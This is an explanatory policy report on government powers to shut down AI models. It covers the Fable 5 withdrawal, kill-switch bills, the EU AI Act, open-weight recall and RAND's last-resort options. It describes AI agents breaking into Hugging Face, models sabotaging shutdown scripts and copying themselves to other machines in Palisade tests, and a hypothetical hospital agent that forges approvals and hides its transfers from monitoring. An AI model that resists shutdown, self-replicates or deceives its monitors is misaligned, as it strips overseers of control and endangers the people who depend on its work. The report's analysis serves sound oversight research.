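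The withdrawal was quick because both models were hosted. Every request passed through a service that Anthropic could close, whether the user reached it directly or through a cloud partner such as Amazon. The government only had to send an order to one company within its jurisdiction, without finding copies of the models or knowing which data centres they ran in.

### The Pentagon dispute

Some observers suspected that Anthropic was being punished, because it had been fighting another part of the government since the start of the year. Its terms prohibited the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. According to the court opinion cited in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026),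 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until the 27th to accept, and Anthropic refused on the 26th.

Hegseth then declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) quotes both announcements. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company's products a supply-chain risk. The designation used an authority the government normally reserves for foreign adversaries, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* (2026), and put a $200 million contract at risk. Three days later, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days.

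The Pentagon argued that a supplier's restrictions could make a model fail during an operation, and that the law, not the supplier, should set the limits on military use. Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. The company also accused the government of retaliating against it for its views.

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so the dispute went to two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin struck down one designation on 27 August, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated. One of her reasons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), was that the Pentagon had continued to seek work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. In Washington, the federal appeals court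 upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had ample support for finding a security risk. He pointed to the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

Both rulings can stand because they concern different laws. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but civilian agencies may use Claude, and so may contractors in their other work. After the September decision, Anthropic said it was considering an appeal to the full court, and Axios expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling. Anthropic's relations with the Commerce Department had improved by then. In Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), the commerce secretary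 said on 2 September that he trusted the company and that "they've done what we asked."

The two disputes involved different kinds of control. In June, the government could stop a model it didn't own. In the Pentagon dispute, it could stop buying Claude and press others to do the same, but it did not get Anthropic to supply a model for the uses the company had ruled out. The power to withdraw a system gives only indirect control over what it does, as a bargaining threat. Katsas's worry about sudden shutdowns also applies to the government, whose letter caused anyone relying on Fable 5 on 12 June to lose it without warning.

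### Licensing in all but name

For eighteen days, Anthropic needed a licence to serve foreigners. Critics argue that a broader, less formal kind of licensing has continued since. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers to show the government new models before release but disclaimed any intention of creating a mandatory licensing system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* contrasts that disclaimer with what followed. The order to Anthropic came ten days later. On 26 June, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration gave it what Axios called a green light for a broad launch. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion and noted that its author had predicted this when Trump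 signed the executive order.

The White House rejects this description. An official quoted by Quartz (2026) said that the administration does not approve releases, and that developers cooperate voluntarily and alone decide when and how widely to release a model. But a source told CNBC that future launches to selected partners would need explicit government approval (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026, republished by ChinaTechNews).

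Kessler's testimony makes the official position hard to accept. When asked how the government could get the next developer to cooperate, he said companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the executive order. A developer that has watched a competitor lose its best product in an evening will probably feel obliged to comply with a request from the same department. The administration had still not published its framework when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) examined it in October. Developers therefore face something like a licensing requirement, without the published standards and way to appeal that an ordinary licensing system provides.

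Few of the critics object to the power itself. Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to be able to block dangerous releases, with safeguards against favouritism. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review. It mainly fears that a president could secretly favour one developer, or give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election.

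### If the developer or the model had refused

Anthropic had strong reasons to obey. It is an American company, and it agreed in principle that governments should be able to block releases. Fortune (2026) notes that the company had also filed confidentially to go public only weeks earlier, and that its latest valuation was above $900 billion. If Sacks is right that Anthropic had already turned down a request, the legal threat changed its decision within hours. A developer with less to lose might have kept the service running and gone to court. Officials would then have had to seek their own court order or turn to the cloud companies that host the model.

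A foreign developer might have ignored the letter. In July, China's Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which CNBC judged to have largely caught up with Fable 5. Commerce has no comparable power over Moonshot. Khawam (2026) also points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that even a cooperative developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights.

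The episode provides no evidence about whether an operator could switch off a model that resists, because Fable 5 had no part in the decision and no apparent opportunity to obstruct it. Anthropic closed access at a point the model could not reach, which is where the Palisade experiments suggest an operator should keep the switch. Closing the service would not have stopped a copy running elsewhere.

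Withdrawing public access also does nothing to stop a model that has no customers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a month later ran mostly on an unreleased model inside OpenAI, and a ban on public access would not have stopped any of them. To stop them, the government would have needed to know about the runs, order OpenAI to end them and check that it had done so. Lutnick's letter dealt only with who could access a model, and members of Congress have since proposed explicit powers to order a shutdown.

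## The AI Kill Switch Act and other shutdown laws

In June, the US government took an AI model offline using an export rule written for other purposes. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The bill would require the largest AI companies to keep the means to stop their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to stop those systems. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the announcement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, presents the bill as a response to both events, but the bill's wording doesn't fit either event well.

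### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to AI systems whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing power at American cloud prices. A company has duties under it only if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or a product that incorporates one.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
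- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Monique Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, says few companies will reach the revenue threshold, which should reassure businesses that merely use AI.

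The revenue condition may also leave out the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so the model earned nothing in 2025. If the $500 million has to come from that system alone, the bill could not have covered Fable 5 before January 2027. Reading the condition to include a company's revenue from all its large systems would avoid this problem. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that would write the detailed rules, could settle the question, because the bill requires it to revise both definitions within 90 days of enactment and then every year.

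A developer that only publishes its model's weights for download probably falls outside the bill, since it runs no service for others. Chipmakers, network operators and electricity utilities also have no duties under it, although they own some of the switches in the CSET paper's scheme.

### What a company must be able to do

CISA would have 90 days to issue rules requiring each covered company to maintain the technical ability to:

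- stop inference, the computation that produces a model's replies
- end users' access to the system
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down

The sponsors also describe a duty to be able to throttle, or slow, a system. In the text, throttling appears only on a list of graduated measures that DHS must consider when it writes the rules. The list also includes disabling one capability and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. DHS must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

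CISA would have 90 days to issue the binding rules and 180 days to publish voluntary standards for carrying out a shutdown. Companies might therefore have to comply with the rules for three months before seeing any official advice on how to do so.

The text does not require a company to rehearse a shutdown or let outsiders test it, although CISA might add this in its rules. Outside testers can find vulnerabilities that a company doesn't know about. According to Axios, METR found several in Anthropic's monitoring system by attacking it for three weeks. A company that has never tested its off switch under pressure could sincerely report that it has one and later find that it doesn't work.

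### The definition of losing control

DHS could issue an order only after a "covered incident", of which there are four kinds:

- Someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
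- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs.

In a loss-of-control scenario, the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill gives four examples: disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure or another high-stakes setting, changing safety restrictions without permission, subverting a monitoring or shutdown mechanism, and gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

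The Reuters report *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes loss of control as a model carrying out a risky action that its developer did not intend. The bill's definition is wider, because it sets no minimum level of risk. It also covers systems that people can still stop, although "loss of control" usually means that they cannot. An office agent that disabled a shutdown script to finish its work, as models did in Palisade's experiments, would qualify even if its operator stopped it a minute later. The bill sets a threshold of harm only for the second kind of incident. The broad definition helps DHS act before anyone dies, but it leaves officials a great deal of discretion.

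The definition is narrow in one respect, since all four kinds of incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, whereas the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. DHS could reply that the agents had left the controlled environment in which red-teaming, as the bill defines it, takes place. That argument might succeed for the agents running on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, but it would not help with the unreleased model, on which most of the agents ran.

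The June withdrawal fits the bill even less well. Amazon's researchers had shown that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model had not pursued a goal of its own, deceived a monitor or caused any deaths. The bill's graduated measures are meant for a credible risk of an incident, but an emergency order requires a finding that one has occurred. DHS would therefore have struggled to issue the June order under this bill, although its sponsors say it addresses models with insufficient guardrails.

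### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, would decide whether an incident had occurred. The Secretary would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need their agreement. The bill sets no time limit for the decision. Any action DHS orders must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy.

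The company would then have to act "as soon as practicable", tell users how the order affects them, and confirm that it had complied. DHS would check compliance through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so an order could stop or withdraw a model but not delete it, which preserves evidence. DHS would have to report each order to Congress, though the bill gives no deadline.

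A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule. A wrongly accused company could therefore lose its main product for a week before even the Secretary responds.

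The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The larger fine would overwhelm a company that barely meets the $500 million revenue threshold, since it earns about $1.4 million a day from the system. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue from its model earns about $82 million a day, so it might find defiance affordable for a while. DHS must also give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing a fine. It can also refer the case to the Attorney General, who can ask a federal court to intervene, and this would probably be more useful in a real emergency.

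### Where the bill stands

The bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee at the end of November, according to Broadband Breakfast. PolicyRisk, a legislative tracker, lists cosponsors from both parties up to 5 October, most of them Democrats, and no recorded votes. Lieu wants the House to pass it in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress in January. If Congress does not act by then, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu would be in a stronger position to do so, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on 18 November and will hold the majority in January.

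The Senate has made no more progress. On 16 September, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. His bill would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Kennedy said the companies would decide whether to use the switch, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected and proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks instead. Kennedy rejected this as another delay. He told Fox News, in *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026), that Republican senators had "no appetite" for any action.

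Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey Republican, introduced a House bill with the same name as Kennedy's on 24 September. *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan bill of 15 September that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for controlling AI agents. One of its sponsors, Josh Gottheimer, complained that nobody can see the agents on American networks or verify who built them. The bill therefore concerns finding agents, which must happen before a shutdown order can be carried out.

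### California, Europe and Britain

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of AI models costing more than $100 million to train to be able to shut them down completely. Developers would also have had to be able to stop training, so the duty would have begun before release. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing that it focused on the largest models without regard to how people used them, and that smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

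On 18 September 2026, Newsom partly reversed himself with an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill amid alarm over rogue AI (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order directs the state's Government Operations Agency to speed up the introduction of recent AI oversight laws (*Newsom Expands AI Oversight, Advances 'Kill Switch'*, 2026). It also calls for experts to consider an off switch and independent audits, but does not yet require an off switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026). Newsom named the experts five days later.

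Federal legislation might limit what California can do with their advice. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill on advanced AI, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors has since proposed letting states keep stricter laws. Lieu has said he would reject a bill that prevents states from exceeding federal standards.

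The European Union's AI Act is already law, though its duties take effect in stages. Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to design them so that human overseers can use a "stop" button or a similar procedure to halt them in a safe state. National authorities can order the withdrawal of a system that presents a risk. The European Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and can fine a developer that fails to comply.

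| Measure | What it covers | Who must be able to stop it | Who may order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Systems above the cost threshold, from companies above the revenue threshold | The company offering the system | Secretary of Homeland Security, after an incident |
| Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (proposed) | Advanced models sold in the US | The developer | The developer alone |
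| California's executive order | No shutdown duty yet | Nobody yet | Nobody yet |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Systems with specified sensitive uses | The maker builds in the means, and the user's staff oversee it | The overseers, or a national authority |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models on the EU market | The developer must carry out a withdrawal | European Commission |

The European rules for high-risk systems depend on what a system is for, so they can cover a small but dangerous product that Lieu and Moran's thresholds would miss. They also put the stop button close to the people who would notice a problem. But the Commission regulates general-purpose models through a process of evaluations and possible talks with the developer, and Europe has no equivalent of an emergency order that takes effect while the company appeals. The AI Act also exempts research and testing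 before a product reaches the market, so it has the same difficulty as the American bill with incidents like the one at Hugging Face.

Britain's government refused to require a kill switch. Hale (2026), in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reported the refusal on 14 September under a quotation warning that Britain would still be at the mercy of systems "created in the US". The point about jurisdiction is sound, because a British order cannot stop a model in an American data centre. But even without control over the model itself, Britain could require companies to be able to cut off access within the country, or require hospitals and banks to prepare for another government cutting it off.

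### Would a mandatory switch help?

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, says in the sponsors' announcement of the bill that no law guarantees that the companies building the most powerful models can shut them down. Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that kill switches may need to become mandatory. Companies may have good reason to keep this ability without a law, but even the richest developers evidently vary in how prepared they are. Anthropic withdrew two models within hours in June, while OpenAI took hours to begin stopping its agents after the July alert and at first overlooked one version.

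Supporters also want the government's authority settled before an emergency. The June letter rested on a doubtful reading of export law. A clear statute would set out in advance who decides, on what grounds and how to appeal. The announcement cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability. However, the institute favours regulation, and voters who support an off switch may disagree about who should control it.

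This creates a danger of political misuse. The president can fire the Secretary of Homeland Security at will, and a federal judge found in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. An official who wanted to punish a developer could find a minor incident that fits the bill's loose definition of a loss-of-control scenario, and the developer would remain offline during its appeal. The bill also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might find it hard to check the official account.

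Defenders can argue that the bill is more restrained than the government's June letter. The bill requires an incident, consultation, a proportionate response, a report to Congress and a route to court, and the letter came with few of these. This is a good argument for replacing the export power, but the bill leaves that power in place, so Commerce could still send another letter whenever the bill's conditions on DHS were inconvenient. The bill would do more to prevent misuse if it made its own procedure the only way to order a domestic shutdown.

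Paul objected to the disruption Kennedy's bill might cause, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu and Moran's revenue threshold would exempt most makers of such software, but patients would not necessarily be safer, because an order against the developer of a covered model would also stop any software that runs on it. The graduated measures answer the objection better, because suspending one account or disabling one capability may be enough.

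Several critics doubt that an order would work. DW notes that the government would still depend on the cooperation of profit-driven companies. Semafor adds that a capable model might hide its motives, disable the switch or copy itself across the internet. The bill can compel a slow or reluctant company to prepare, but no statute can make a technical safeguard work against a system able to defeat it. This makes the audit after an order valuable, because DHS must check independently that the system has stopped.

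The bill would do little about foreign developers or models that people have already downloaded. Its definition of a covered company has no nationality requirement, so a Chinese developer with enough revenue would formally be subject to it, but an order would be hard to enforce against a company with no American staff or assets. Lieu replies in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, that advanced closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, are the ones already hacking other companies. This justifies starting with them, but the argument will be less persuasive if models that anyone can download become capable of the same attacks.

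### Keeping services running after a shutdown

The bill would protect customers only indirectly. A developer would have to notify users once DHS had issued an order, and DHS would have to consider including backup systems in its rules, but a business that relies on the model would have no duty to prepare. TechRepublic raised this concern in *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) within days of the bill's introduction. Some customers are already adding terms similar to a kill switch to their contracts with AI suppliers, according to TechTarget.

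A business with no replacement for its AI model can quickly build up a backlog when the model goes offline. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 claims a day, and AI agents handle 8,000 of them while staff handle the rest. If the model is offline for eighteen days, as Fable 5 was, and the insurer has no replacement, 144,000 claims will go unprocessed. An older model that can handle 6,000 a day would reduce the backlog to 36,000, and the insurer could process the most urgent claims first.

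The older model is a useful backup only if the shutdown order does not cover it too, so a second supplier gives better protection. Customers also need their own copies of the records and instructions their agents use, because they may lose access to the developer's service without warning.

These preparations also make it easier to order a shutdown. An official who knows that hospitals and banks can manage for a week has less reason to hesitate, and a company has less reason to resist. Regulators could therefore help by requiring critical services to have continuity plans, even if Congress never passes a kill switch bill.

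### An invented emergency

A hypothetical logistics firm sells 300 hospitals an agent for ordering and moving medicines. The agent runs on a large developer's hosted model. The bill covers the developer but not the firm, because the firm earns only $40 million a year. The agent's task is to prevent shortages, and one of its rules forbids it to transfer medicines between hospitals without a pharmacist's approval.

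On Monday, some instances of the agent begin making transfers themselves and recording them as approved. Pharmacists at two hospitals notice missing stock. The logistics firm sees valid approvals in its records, assumes a driver has made a mistake and tells neither the developer nor DHS. The bill does not require it to tell either of them.

On Thursday, a third hospital runs out of a sedative. The firm's engineers discover the false approvals and call the developer, which could suspend the firm's account immediately without a shutdown order. But that would leave 300 hospitals without their ordering system, so the firm begs for a few days to prepare a manual one.

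The developer must also decide whether this is a covered incident. Its lawyers could argue that preventing shortages is the goal the firm intended. The stronger view is that it qualifies, because the agent bypassed a safety restriction without permission and hid its actions from the firm's monitoring. Even if the developer agrees, it has 15 days after learning of the incident to report it, so it could lawfully wait until the Friday two weeks later.

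If it reports the next day instead, CISA's staff examine the evidence, and the Secretary consults the Commerce Department and the intelligence director. They have to choose between suspending one account and stopping the whole model. Suspending the account is enough if the firm's instructions caused the problem, but not if agents at other companies are doing the same thing. Only the developer can search its other customers' records quickly, so the government needs its help to choose a proportionate order.

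On Saturday, the Secretary orders the developer to cut off the firm's agents and to provide an earlier version that only suggests orders for pharmacists to approve. The developer can cut off the agents within minutes, because they cannot work without its service. The developer notifies the logistics firm, which has to contact the hospitals and recall deliveries already on the road. The developer has until Monday to ask for reconsideration, and the order remains in effect while it waits.

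The process is most likely to fail between the first missing medicines and the report to DHS. The firm that first saw the problem had no duty to report it, and the developer had to report it but had two weeks to do so. Earlier reporting would help more than a larger fine. California's SB 53, a transparency law for advanced AI signed in 2025, also generally allows 15 days, but it shortens the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Congress could copy the 24-hour deadline and require businesses that run agents in critical services to alert the model's developer just as quickly. Some alerts would be false, but a false alert is much less disruptive than an unnecessary shutdown.

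## Open-weight models and the problem of stopping every copy

Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 in an evening because the model was hosted. Developers can't do this with an open-weight model once thousands of people have downloaded it, and nobody keeps a list of who has a copy.

### GLM-5.2, from release to recall

GLM-5.2 is a language model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Willison (2026) reports in *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM* that Z.ai released it to paying subscribers on 13 June 2026, the day after the order to Anthropic, and published the weights three days later. Its 753 billion weights take up 1.51 terabytes, which can be downloaded in less than three and a half hours at one gigabit per second. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that GLM-5.2 led all open-weight models on a test of producing business documents and came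 third overall, behind two Claude models.

Z.ai posted the weights on two public sites, Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart ModelScope. A cloud company can then host the model for its customers, a business can install it on its own machines, and a hobbyist can train it further and publish the result under a new name. Any of them can pass on copies without telling Z.ai.

Z.ai's licence allows all of this. It is the MIT licence, a short standard text for free software that lets anyone use, alter, sell and redistribute the work as long as copies include the copyright notice and the licence itself. AI Beat (2026) notes that it puts no limits on commercial use, hosting or further training, and Z.ai promises "no regional limits" in its own description of the model, quoted by SemiAnalysis. Z.ai can therefore require people to keep its name on the model, but the licence gives it no control over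 how they use the model.

Suppose Z.ai discovered that GLM-5.2 was dangerous and wanted it back. It could close its hosted service within minutes, delete the files it had posted, and ask both hosting sites to remove copies that other people had uploaded. New users would have more trouble finding the model, and cautious businesses might stop using it. But the MIT licence has no clause for withdrawing permission, and lawyers generally think that anyone who already has a copy may keep using it. Z.ai would not know how many copies were left. It could not repair them either, because a downloaded model does not fetch updates from its developer.

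Z.ai would still own whatever rights the law recognises in the weights, though it is unsettled how far copyright protects numbers that a training algorithm produced. It could sell those rights or release its next model on stricter terms, but it would have no effective control over the copies.

Z.ai gave its rights away, but a stricter licence would not have let it recall its model. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Within days, programmers had the smallest version running on a laptop. Meta had kept the legal right to object, and it sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but people went on sharing the files and Meta could not recall them. That July, it published the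 successor, Llama 2, under a licence that allowed most commercial use.

### The case for models that nobody can withdraw

If a developer cannot recall a model, nobody can take it away from its users. The insurer whose claims pile up during a shutdown could keep a copy of GLM-5.2 as a backup without worrying about another letter like Lutnick's. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* argues that open-weight models become more attractive as the US government and American companies tighten their restrictions.

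Hugging Face's investigation of the July intrusion is the best example of open-weight models benefiting security. The company used GLM-5.2 because hosted models refused the work. Running the model on its own machines also meant that neither the attackers' data nor the stolen credentials in it left the company. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model before they need one. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

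Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 analysed the malware without safety restrictions, and attackers can use it in the same way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says open models encourage innovation, competition and independent scrutiny, but warns that people can remove their safeguards quickly and cheaply. A developer can monitor a hosted model for misuse and close the account responsible, but people can run an open model without an account with its publisher.

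The institute estimates that the best open models are four to eight months behind the best closed ones. A dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may therefore appear in a downloadable one within a year. The institute still thinks strong safeguards on the leading models are worthwhile, because they give defenders time to prepare. For example, a software company can use those months to find and fix flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

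### Can a model copy itself?

People made all the copies of LLaMA and GLM-5.2 described so far. Stopping every copy would be much harder if a model could copy itself. It would need to obtain its weights, find computers to run on, install itself on them and keep running without anyone noticing.

*RepliBench*, a set of 86 tasks from UK AISI, tests these abilities separately. The five leading models in the original study could rent machines from cloud companies and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They struggled to pass identity checks and to keep a copy running, and the study concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat. On some of the tasks, the best score rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by summer 2025. UK AISI still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves without being told to.

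The Palisade study *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models, when told to, could break into another machine and install a working copy of an AI model there. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse, while Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. OpenAI's models rose from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. These hosted models had no access to their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model from the Chinese company Alibaba instead.

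The open-weight models copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough to run on a single chip, succeeded in 33% of attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread after a single instruction from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy started the next attack without human help. Euronews (2026) concludes that shutting down one infected machine would not be enough.

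The test was easy in important respects. Each target had one deliberate, simple flaw and no further defences, and the researchers had arranged for each copy to find the next target. The rates also leave out refusals, which were common for some models. GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time, so it produced a working copy in only about 15% of all runs. The study measured whether models can copy themselves when asked, and provides little evidence about whether they would choose to.

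Palisade's director, Jeffrey Ladish, warned that we are approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security expert Jamieson O'Reilly replied that the test environments were "like soft jelly" and that even moderate monitoring would make the results look much less frightening. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worry more about criminals using such agents than about AI going out of control on its own.

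O'Reilly's objection was stronger in May than it is now, because two months later OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face despite its monitoring. But the agents' models kept running at OpenAI throughout, so the attack does not show that an agent could also keep a hidden copy of itself running. A criminal could spread a small open-weight model even if the model did nothing to keep itself running, and could restart it after every failure.

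### RAND's last resorts

If a dangerous system had already spread to unknown machines in many countries, nobody could switch it off site by site. The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options the United States might use alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumes that the system threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government, because nothing less could justify the damage they would cause. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, which he considers better whenever the targets are known.

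The most destructive option is an electromagnetic pulse. A nuclear weapon detonated high above the ground releases a burst of energy that creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy the electronics attached to them. Nobody knows how well this would work against computers indoors. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse about tenfold, and large data centres may have similar protection. A single detonation would produce a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150.

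The pulses would also wreck the power grids and communications that people would need to survive and fight the AI. Other nuclear states would see what looked exactly like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer thinks all the conditions for using this option are extremely unlikely to be met.

The second option, shutting down the internet, would keep the system from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do this:

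- **Routing.** The largest network companies could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and all or nearly all of them would have to act at once.
- **The address system.** The operators of the servers at the top of the internet's directory could turn them off. Nine of the twelve operators have their headquarters in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the directory that last for about a day, and an AI could use numerical addresses without it.
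- **Physical connections.** Engineers could disconnect the exchanges and undersea cables that link networks. There are more than 1,000 exchanges and 600 active or planned cables, along with satellites and private links, so some traffic would always get through.

Any of these would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems, but would leave the AI on the machines it was already on. People would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

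The third option is to use other software against the rogue system. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue system needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the system's copies. These programs would do less damage than a pulse or an internet shutdown, and the hunters could run on whole data centres while the rogue system used whatever machines it could find. However, a program capable enough to win might itself escape control, while strict limits might make it lose. The rogue system might also find and use any off switch built into the vermin.

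Vermeer judges that none of the three is likely to be reliable, although he thinks the third has the best chance. He recommends planning joint responses with other countries beforehand and, above all, preventing the situation from arising. His pessimism depends partly on the limits he set, because a government that had prepared with its allies would have more precise options. A government would also need to work out who was responsible for an attack. This emerged as a key need in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

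### An off switch built in advance

MIRI, the institute behind much of the early work on corrigibility, proposes preparing in advance to halt AI. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) use "Off Switch" to mean the technical, legal and institutional means of halting dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. They expect superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to cause human extinction if companies build it soon. But they argue that even people who doubt this should want an Off Switch, because it would also help against terrorism and other threats.

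Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn the idea into a draft treaty led by the United States and China. It relies mainly on chips, which are much easier to find than software:

1. Governments locate existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, inspections and intelligence work.
2. They move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities. The H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.
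3. They track new chips from the factory onwards.
4. Inspectors check how people use the chips. Training a model with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations is forbidden, and anything between 10²² and 10²⁴ needs approval.

An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At half that speed, 16 of them would need roughly four years to reach the forbidden level, so a group hiding a cluster that small could not quickly train a large model.

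The treaty would do much less about existing models, because it limits training but lets people keep running current systems. GLM-5.2, for example, would remain on the machines of people who had downloaded it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that controlling the use of a finished model would take more invasive measures, so they want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous one. Barnett and Scher list as an open question how far AI could spread before an off switch became infeasible. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* warns that such a spread could make models impossible to control. A register of large clusters would still help in an emergency, because it would show officials where copies of a very large model could be running.

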